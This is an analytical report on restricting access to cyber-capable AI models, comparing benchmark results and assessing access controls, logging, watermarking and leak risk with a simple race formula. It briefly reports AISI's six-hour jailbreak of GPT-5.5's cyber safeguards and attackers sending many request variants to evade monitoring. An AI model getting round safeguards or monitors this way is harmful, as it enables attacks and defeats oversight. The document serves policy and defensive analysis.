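AISI uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level exercises and Mythos 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The expert scores it lists for four models would all fit 105 attempts each, in which case GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take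 a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

Mosk gives Mythos a higher score on the expert exercises, 73%, taken from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published earlier in April. It isn't clear why the score later fell to 68.6%, though AISI may have changed the exercises or how it marked them. Over 105 attempts, the difference is about five successes, too few to change the comparison much.

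US test results largely agree with AISI's, although one appears to contradict them. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on capture-the-flag exercises and Mythos scored 65.6%. On ExploitBench, Mythos scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. GPT-5.5 was therefore about as good as Mythos at self-contained exercises, but much worse at turning a flaw in a well-defended program into an attack.

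The average scores on ExploitBench also understate the gap. The Decoder reported that, in results from the test's developers, Mythos was able to run arbitrary code using 21 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 using two.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds two other explanations. Some of the first comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, leaving little room for a gap. Some also used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received. AISI tested a newer version in May. Its report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, says the newer version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no other model had done.

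Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber tests into one scale. On that scale, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The margins are wide (3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 could be much smaller than the four months between the two estimates.

Epoch is less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools they had already used. If older public models can find most of the same flaws, restricting Mythos mainly withholds the ability to exploit them.

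OpenAI soon caught up on exploitation too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 74.2%, according to OpenAI's own figures, which the security firm Penligent relayed in *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*. Both scores are well above CAISI's, so only figures from the same source are comparable. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, 93 days after the Mythos announcement, or about half of Graham's shortest estimate.

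### When the rival has restrictions too

A rival model's matching score doesn't mean that attackers have the same capability. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for its capability tests, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol is an adequate substitute for an attacker whom OpenAI has not vetted only if they can get past its safeguards.

Bypassing a model's safeguards can be easier than it sounds. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from testing how effective the final version was.

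The Decoder suggested that, given GPT-5.5's results, Anthropic's extra caution over Mythos had been unnecessary. Other sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. This is weak evidence that releasing Mythos would have been safe, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was much worse than Mythos at developing attacks.

A second restricted programme also gives outsiders another way to get a similar model. Suppose two developers each give 50 organisations a similar model, and each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking it each month. The chance that neither model leaks in a month is 0.37, compared with 0.61 for one programme. The first developer has no say in how the second vets its recipients.

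Defenders can still gain from such a rival model, because its developer may give access to people the first developer turned away. In the spring, while the White House was reportedly urging Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and US allies sign up for its own vetted programme.

### Models anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Nobody can recall published weights, so a capable enough open-weight model permanently ends the defenders' head start, even over attackers without special access.

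AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. Distillation may be one reason the lag has shrunk.

AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which puts the lag at four months. CAISI independently found the same two models comparable on cyber capability. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. A full-length run of that attack cost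 about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

Before Mythos, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind can reliably complete tasks roughly a third to a half as long.

AISI says that its estimate covers only cyber skills and that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It considers the network simulations weaker evidence than the short exercises because there are only a few simulations and they lack the active defenders a real company might have. Most importantly for Mythos, AISI warns that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. The apparent narrowing is also a little uncertain, because the new range is based on two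 open models and overlaps with the old one.

Other estimates are similar. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the overall gap, not just the gap in cyber skills, at four to eight months. In June, AISI's Andrew Strait put the gap at five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

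AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate of the lag since July, but it has tested a newer model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot released as a hosted service on 16 July. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

| Model | Who could use it | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that completed all 32 | ExploitBench score |
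|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Approved organisations | 22 (early version) | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with safeguards | About 22 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 11 | None reported | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by download | 17 | 1 of 10 | 32% |

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, so small differences in the last column mean little.

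Before Mythos, no model had completed the 32-step attack. A little over three months after the Mythos announcement, Kimi K3, which would soon be available for public download, completed it once in ten attempts. On average, though, Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6, which had completed 16 steps in AISI's April evaluation. Opus 4.6 was five months older, so this fits the estimated lag.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at developing attacks. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution with any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the most capable models did so with an average of 20. If the lag of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. The Kimi K3 results suggest that open-weight models would catch up sooner at attacking poorly defended networks than at attacking a modern browser.

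### What tools can add to a weaker model

These comparisons treat capability as a property of the model alone. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that it belongs to the model together with the software around it, which might choose what code to examine, run the tests and discard false alarms. In their study, a very small model found all nine flaws planted in a program with such software, but none that a crash test could confirm without it. They accept that restricting a dangerous model is necessary but say it isn't enough, because someone with good tools may not need that model.

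The small model contributed little to their result, which came almost entirely from hand-built tools run on a test program with planted flaws. Riegler and colleagues cite stronger evidence from another project, AgentFlow, which used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a real web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten.

Most attackers can't do this. AgentFlow took experts to build and ran on 192 specialised chips for a week, which would cost about $97,000 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model matched Mythos, but the user had to do more of this supporting work. A state agency or a rich criminal group could manage that, but the petty attackers in Commey's model mostly couldn't, at least until someone publishes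 easy-to-use tools.

Sceptics of the restriction also cite AISLE, a start-up that says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. But recognising a flaw after someone has announced it is easier than finding it first.

Some evidence suggests that weaker models did not replace Mythos in practice. Chinese technology companies had no access to it, but they could use models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others, and had staff skilled enough to build tools around them. Mosk found that by June, the number of flaws disclosed by Glasswing firms had risen to more than four times their 2025 average, while Chinese firms showed no comparable increase. Money may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing. Disclosures also cover only the flaws that defenders chose to publish, so they don't measure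 what attackers may have found with a weaker model.

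## What each control does and how it fails

A developer can't stop a rival from releasing a comparable model, but it can make its own model harder to leak. Most controls aim to prevent leaks by changing who has access or what they can do with it. Marked copies and logs can only reveal a leak after it happens, and withdrawing access limits how long it lasts. A developer needs these as well as preventive controls, because someone can break a promise not to leak without the developer knowing.

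### Promises and the threat of exclusion

Most embargoes start with a promise from the recipients, backed by the threat of losing access. OpenAI's published terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak, forbid a participating company from sharing its login details or selling access to the model's abilities without written consent. The company is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts, and it must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use. If a breach harms someone else, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on its liability.

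Unlimited liability makes L in the condition G < pL much larger than the value of the account, but it does little to raise p, the chance of getting caught. It also gives an employee who has lent a login to a friend a good reason not to report it. And the promise doesn't bind outsiders, such as the contractor's friends in the Discord group.

A confidentiality rule can also cover too much. Project Glasswing at first required members to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, and critics said this could leave smaller organisations exposed to attack. In May 2026 Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code outside the programme, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). This allowed more people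 to work on repairing a flaw, though any of them could also leak it before it was repaired.

### Limiting the number of recipients

Having fewer recipients reduces the chances of a deliberate or accidental leak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October, has three tiers, and the two that allow attack work cap the number of users.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users per organisation | Target for a decision |
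|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Administrators count towards the cap in Anthropic's developer console. If an organisation exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within it.

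Anthropic has not published a limit on the number of organisations, and 40 organisations, each at the Red Team cap, would have 3,000 users in total. The caps also leave out people at suppliers and cloud hosts. The Mythos leak came through a contractor, so a lower limit on Glasswing members would not have prevented it.

### Identity checks

Identity checks are meant to keep out impostors and people using someone else's account. OpenAI launched its programme in February with automated checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic asks individuals for an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and applicants for Red Team Access must also show they do real security work. A small testing firm can qualify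 with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference.

Further checks protect the account after approval. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use a physical security key whose login secret can't be copied off it, which rules out secrets stored on a phone. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber accepts programs' requests only from approved network addresses. This makes a stolen password or key harder to use elsewhere. Anthropic's Defense tier requires members to replace their API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would then work for three and a half days on average, unless the thief could also get its replacement. From 15 December, the tier will stop accepting API keys.

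These checks establish who someone is, but not what they will do with the model. A genuine tester can still run requests for a friend. A state agency could probably set up a small testing firm that met Anthropic's criteria, although it would need to keep up the pretence for a year. Organisations also vouch for some of their own precautions, such as background checks.

The checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, but it didn't say whether anyone unqualified had got in. OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

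### The US government's trusted partners

Under the June executive order in the Federal Register, the government helps developers choose the trusted partners who get early access. The government might know of a company's ties to a foreign intelligence agency when the developer doesn't, so it could plausibly help choose safer recipients.

It has been hard to tell who qualifies for access, or even who decides. In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had started choosing which companies could use the newest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC's source said the choice would be made through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse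 for software flaws.

The administration finished its framework by early August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Outsiders didn't know which organisations could become trusted partners, or whether foreign governments were eligible. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America right now".

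More is known about security during the government's own 30-day review. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework calls for high-security environments, detailed records of who uses each model, and limits on employees' access. These precautions are sensible, but they cover the period before the trusted partners get access.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours large companies, which have read the rules. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a small company can't prepare to meet criteria it hasn't seen. A coalition from the left and right has called for publication. The government could publish the criteria without naming the partners. Keeping their names secret might deny attackers a list of targets, but it doesn't justify hiding the criteria.

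### Hidden addresses and supplier audits

A developer can keep an unreleased model's name and web address secret so outsiders don't know where to send requests. This barely inconveniences legitimate users, but it fails if someone can guess the address, as happened with Mythos Preview and the OBR forecast. Adding eight random letters to the address would create about 209 billion possibilities, which would take a program about 6,600 years to try at one per second. But anyone who knows the address can share it, so the server still has to check who is sending each request.

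Supplier audits deal with leaks through firms that work for the developer. An auditor might check which of the supplier's staff can reach the model, whether they still need to, and what technical details the supplier keeps. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use with outside evaluators, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each role needs, and records of who did what. The contractor in the Mythos leak evaluated models, so these precautions would have been relevant.

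An audit can miss someone who joins the supplier a week after it, or a weakness at one of the supplier's own suppliers. It also takes staff time, which a small evaluation firm may not have. The developer then has to act on what it learns, for instance by changing any naming or hosting details that a breach like Mercor's has exposed.

### Sealed environments and restricted outputs

A sealed environment, such as a press lockup, lets people work with material but not take it away. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised reading rooms for sensitive documents and secure enclaves for the model itself. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments that can let an evaluator run an analysis without seeing the underlying data. Current enclaves need everyone involved to be online at the same time, which may be acceptable for an evaluation but not for repairing software.

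A developer can instead let people use the model but restrict what they get back. In August Anthropic connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access, and the company is helping partners build similar tools. Under the verification programme, a security firm can also run the model for its customers and send them only finished work that its staff have checked. A hospital could then benefit from Mythos without having an account that someone could steal.

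Restricted outputs can still leak useful information. Claude Security is for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, so a dishonest customer could scan a program that thousands of others rely on and keep the results. Restricting outputs also hampers honest testers who need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious.

Volume limits, such as those on copying weights or extracting a model's reasoning, mainly slow large thefts. They don't help much against an intruder who wants one piece of attack code.

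### Marked copies

The holder of a secret document can give every recipient a slightly different copy. If one of them publishes their copy, the differences show whose it was.

Suppose a developer sends 50 organisations a written warning about a flaw. It picks places in the text where either of two words would do. Each independent choice doubles the number of possible versions, so k choices can distinguish up to 2^k recipients. Five choices give only 32 versions, so the developer needs six, which give 64. It numbers the recipients from 1 to 50 and writes each number as six binary digits. Each digit sets the word at one place, with 0 for one word and 1 for the other.

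| Place | Word for 0 | Word for 1 | Recipient 13 (001101) | Recipient 22 (010110) | Mixed copy (000100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | big | large | large | large |
| 2 | begin | start | begin | start | begin |
| 3 | about | roughly | roughly | about | about |
| 4 | many | numerous | numerous | numerous | numerous |
| 5 | fix | repair | fix | repair | fix |
| 6 | quickly | rapidly | rapidly | quickly | quickly |

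If recipient 13 posts the whole warning, the six words identify it. If it posts only a paragraph containing two of those words, about a dozen recipients remain under suspicion.

The scheme fails when recipients pool their copies. Recipients 13 and 22 can compare theirs and find the four places where the copies differ. By choosing either word at each place, they can make 16 versions. Two are their own copies, and each of the other 14 points to an innocent recipient. The mixed copy in the table, for example, points to recipient 4.

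A longer document can withstand this better. Suppose it has 60 such places and the developer assigns the words at random. Two people can have made a mixed copy only if the word at each place appears in at least one of their own copies. An innocent pair passes that test at any one place with probability 3/4, and at all 60 with probability 0.75^60, or about one in 31 million. A match is therefore strong evidence against at least one of the pair. Larger groups of leakers are harder to catch because the number of places needed grows roughly with the square of the group's size, and a one-page warning soon has too few.

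A leaker can also have an AI model rewrite the text in seconds. Marks in the facts, such as a slightly different figure in each copy, are more likely to survive rewriting, but they give defenders wrong information.

All of this depends on the holder seeing the leaked copy. Luigi Auriemma recognised data in the leaked Windows attack code, so the data worked as an accidental mark, but only because someone had posted the code publicly.

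Marking the use of a model is harder because the model writes a new answer to every request, so there is no fixed document to mark. A developer could slightly bias the model's choice of words, with a different secret pattern for each account, then check for that pattern in any text that turns up later. But detecting a slight bias takes a fairly long text, and code offers fewer interchangeable choices because the program still has to run. An intruder who uses the code privately may also never let the developer see it.

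### Logging and monitoring

The developer already knows which account sent each request to a hosted model, so a log can do much of what a marked copy does. It can also reveal quiet use, if someone reviews it. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept requests to its Mythos-class models and the models' answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests. For instance, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works, and each could look fairly harmless by itself. The same rules apply when customers reach the models through another company's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

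If logs are kept for only 30 days, and an intruder gets in on the first day of a 90-day window but the developer finds out on the last, two thirds of the record is gone, except for requests that the automated system flagged. The logs also need protecting because they can contain unrepaired flaws. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved staff read them, for example after an automated flag, and records each time they do.

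Many customers objected to the logging. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic spoke to more than 100 businesses and found that they had trouble using models that store their data, especially in regulated industries. In response, Anthropic introduced its September system for monitoring requests without storing them. It also plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control.

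### Withdrawing access

Withdrawing access is a response to a leak that someone has already found. OpenAI's terms let the company suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company suspend a customer's access or end a whole programme, with whatever notice that programme's terms provide.

Withdrawing access cannot recover attack code or weights that an intruder has already copied. It can also hurt the wrong people, as when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June. Individual Daybreak members can lose their approval if they change a security setting, and they then have to reapply with no guarantee of success.

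### The case against tight control

These controls restrict small defenders the most. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's two higher tiers. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, refuse fewer security requests only for Red members, so most independent researchers must use older models for sensitive work or accept the refusals. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

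The checks also block lawful work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on their customers, which include learning what a customer normally does and flagging anything unusual. This is awkward for a tester whose normal work looks like an attack. Both developers warn that even approved users may still have requests refused.

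Some delays are short. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) hit one of Claude's blocks in the morning and had approval by the afternoon. But Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Even two weeks would use up nearly half of a 30-day window.

Attackers who download an open-weight model face none of these checks. Tight control is therefore easier to justify for abilities that no open-weight model has yet, such as reliably turning browser flaws into working attacks, than for routine testing that open-weight models can already do.

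### The controls against the record

In the table, "held" means a control seems to have worked in a known case, and "failed" means that a leak got past it or that it couldn't contain one. "Untested" means no public case clearly shows either.

| Control | What it does | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Promises and exclusion | Prevents | Held for most journal papers; failed when DPtech broke its agreement with Microsoft |
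| Fewer recipients | Prevents | Held when the UK statistics office ended early access and price drift weakened; failed with Mythos Preview, which leaked through a contractor |
| Identity checks | Prevents | Untested: OpenAI removed accounts after a verification error, but no impostor is publicly known |
| Unpublished names and addresses | Prevents | Failed with Mythos Preview and the OBR forecast |
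| Supplier audits | Prevents | Untested: nobody has said publicly whether an audit covered the contractor in the Mythos leak |
| Isolated environments | Prevents | Held for US payroll figures in the Labor Department's lockups; untested for software defenders |
| Limits on what can be taken out | Prevents or limits | Held in part against distillers, who now collect 90 to 99% less data by Anthropic's estimate; untested for Claude Security |
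| Marked copies | Reveals | Untested: the leaked Miqu model had a watermark, but it is unclear whether this identified the leaker |
| Logging and monitoring | Reveals | Held in part against Cathedral, whose activity Anthropic partly detected; failed with the Discord group, which used Mythos for about two weeks |
| Withdrawal of access | Limits | Held for Sora, which OpenAI shut off in about three hours; failed for LLaMA, whose weights Meta could not recall |

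## Estimating how long a staged release holds and whether defenders can use it

Good controls make a leak less likely, but even without a leak, a staged release does little good if the recipients haven't finished their repairs when the early-access window closes. To estimate how much a staged release helps, we need to compare the defenders' speed with the attackers', which Commey does with one formula.

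### A race with a time limit

Suppose defenders finish deploying protection at a constant rate of m per year, and attackers gain an adequate substitute at a constant rate of s per year. If m = 2.5, deployment takes 0.4 years on average, or almost five months. The window lasts T years and ends in public release.

The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is m exp(−mt) dt. They finish first only if attackers still have no substitute by then, which has a chance of exp(−st). Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives

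P = ∫₀ᵀ m exp(−mt) exp(−st) dt = m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)T)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit. The rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey leaves out leaks from the recipients. The next step, which is an addition made here and not part of Commey's paper, treats a leak that reaches attackers as one more way for them to get the model. If such leaks happen independently at a rate k, then s becomes s + k:

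P = m/(m + s + k) × (1 − exp(−(m + s + k)T)).

With m = 2.5 and a three-month window (T = 0.25), protection comes first 46% of the time if there is no rival model and no leak. If attackers gain a substitute at a rate of s = 2, an average wait of six months, the figure drops to 38%. Adding leaks to attackers at a rate of k = 4, or one every three months on average, lowers it to 26%.

Slow deployment causes most of the failure. In the last case, the window fails 74% of the time, and it would fail 54% of the time even if attackers never got the capability. Attackers get it before defenders finish deploying 62% of the time, but in two thirds of those instances the defenders would not have finished before the window closed anyway.

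If many organisations deploy at the same rate, P is also the expected share of them that finish in time. P excludes organisations that never got access or a fix. If the recipients' repairs cover 40% of the software that matters and P is 26%, only about 10% of that software can be expected to be protected in time.

### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from the 26% case and changes one rate at a time, keeping the three-month window.

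| Change | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|
| None (m = 2.5, s = 2, k = 4) | 26% |
| Deployment takes a year on average (m = 1) | 12% |
| Deployment takes three months (m = 4) | 37% |
| Deployment takes one month (m = 12) | 66% |
| Attackers wait a year for a substitute (s = 1) | 28% |
| Attackers wait three months (s = 4) | 22% |
| No leaks to attackers (k = 0) | 38% |
| One leak to attackers a year (k = 1) | 34% |
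| One leak to attackers a month (k = 12) | 15% |

Stopping every leak helps about as much as cutting deployment from five months to three, but cutting it to one month helps far more. Stopping leaks also helps more when defenders deploy quickly. With one-month deployment, it raises the chance from 66% to 83%, a gain of 17 points, compared with 12 points with five-month deployment.

The formula also somewhat overstates defenders' chances of finishing in a short window. It assumes a constant rate, so defenders who haven't finished yet are as likely to finish in the first week as in any later week. Real repairs involve several steps, which makes finishing early less likely. Suppose writing a fix and installing it take 2.4 months each on average, for the same total of 4.8 months. With no attackers, the chance of completing both within three months is 36%, compared with 46% under the formula.

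### Which inputs are guesses

Commey chose 2.5 as an illustrative deployment rate and mostly varied it between 1 and 4. Commey lists the attackers' and defenders' actual times among six quantities that nobody has measured, but the public records help narrow the range.

The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers, reports them to software makers and records how long the makers take to respond. According to Mosk, before Glasswing firms had Mythos, they took no more than 90 days to fix 28% of the flaws the Initiative reported to them. If they fixed flaws at a constant rate, m was about 1.3. Users still had to install the fixes, and Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of 63 days to repair a known flaw.

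The figures for open-source software are harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, which would make m about 26. But they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If those reports were a month old on average, which is a guess, maintainers working at that rate would have patched nearly 90% of them. The two-week average therefore probably covers only the flaws they had already patched. On the same guess about the age of the reports, 75 patches out of 530 gives an m of about 1.8.

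Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. It also said some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about data showing so few flaws patched, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

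The backlog remained in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the 26,153 flaws that Anthropic said it had found with its public ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, which is still under 2%. That share is not a fair estimate of m, because many of the findings were minor and most were still unchecked. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

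Companies fixing their own code can be much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Automatic browser updates can reach users within days, while a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a patch. A range of 1 to 4 is reasonable for protection that depends on many organisations, and 12 or more is possible for a few well-run products.

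A substitute rate of s = 2 fits the finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts the general lag at about eight months, which would make s 1.5. Some attackers will need more time after a model's release before they can use it well, though Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already found new flaws with the open-weight Kimi K3.

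A constant rate also fits this input badly. With s = 2, attackers have a 39% chance of getting a substitute in the first three months. If the lag were exactly six months, that chance would be zero, and rivals would not shorten a three-month window. The example's 38% may therefore be too pessimistic.

The leak rate is mostly a guess. In the eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no confirmed leak from its restricted programme reached attackers. By the rule of three, no leaks in eight months gives an upper limit of about 4.5 a year, so k = 4 is close to the worst case consistent with this record. Quigley and colleagues' less cautious rule gives about 0.6 a year, which would raise the chance of success from 26% to 35%. Neither figure accounts for unnoticed leaks, and the programme quadrupled in size during those eight months.

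### Curious users and attackers

Only some leaks belong in k. If n organisations each leak at a rate h, and a share q of the leaks reach someone who would use them to attack, then

k = qnh.

Fifty organisations that each have a 1% chance of leaking in any given month produce six leaks a year on average. The expected number that reach attackers each year, k, is 4 if two thirds of leaks reach them and 0.6 if one in ten does.

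The Discord group that got into Mythos on launch day reportedly did not use it for hacking. If so, the leak did not shorten the defenders' head start. That is only slightly reassuring, because a developer can't choose who finds a weakness, and a criminal who guessed the same web address would also have gotten in. Curious users can also pass their access to someone with worse intentions, so the developer has to treat every leak as urgent even if q is small.

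The formula treats a leak to attackers as permanent, as if they had stolen the weights. This is too pessimistic for a hosted model, because once the developer cuts off an intruder, defenders have lost their head start only on the programs the intruder already has attack code for.

A staged release can help even if it leaks to an attacker on the first day. Suppose there are ten equally dangerous criminal groups. A public release would give all ten the model on day one, but here the staged release leaks to only one. The defenders will be too late against that group. If the other nine get nothing for three months, the defenders still have a 46% chance of finishing before any of those nine can use the model, and on average they are protected in time against 42% of the threat.

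Early access also speeds up repairs, whether or not anyone else is looking for the same flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Users who have installed the update are protected from attacks on those flaws, however many people had access to the model on launch day.

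### What Glasswing firms did with their time

Mosk's November 2026 study is the best evidence so far on whether defenders used their early access. It compares 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the Chinese firms from access throughout. Mosk estimates the effect of early access from the change in the gap between the two groups. For example, if Glasswing firms' disclosures tripled while Chinese firms' rose by half, the estimated effect would be a doubling.

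The actual effect was an increase of about 120%, or roughly 36 more flaws disclosed per firm each month. Before they had access, the Glasswing firms disclosed an average of 29 each per month. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The number of flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32. When Mosk pretended that the programme had started a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

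Anthropic picked large American companies with strong security teams for Glasswing, while Chinese firms are mostly smaller and work under different disclosure rules. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China and found an increase of about 40% rather than 120%, which is only weakly significant on one of the two main tests. This comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June, so it misses the largest increases, which came later. Even so, it suggests that part of the 120% reflects differences between American and Chinese firms.

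More disclosures could have helped attackers by telling them where to look. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so they made up a smaller share of a larger total. Mosk calls the decline "dilution" and describes it as suggestive, not established.

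Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclose two thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.0% even though attackers are just as active.

Still, it is good news that attackers did not exploit more flaws. The new flaws scored about as high as the old ones on a system that predicts exploitation, so one might have expected more attacks. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Any benefit from finding flaws before attackers do might also take more than six months to appear, since attackers probably prepared many of that summer's attacks before April.

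Mosk found no slowdown in fixes. Glasswing firms repaired flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative at least as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux still typically shipped a fix within a day of a flaw's publication. But Mosk could count only fixed and disclosed flaws, so a long queue of unfixed flaws could have built up without affecting these measurements. The extra disclosures came to about 470 a month across the 13 firms, while the whole programme had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May.

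The study also doesn't show whether users installed the fixes, so it doesn't measure m. It supports the narrower claim that capable firms with early access found many more flaws and published fixes for a good number of them.

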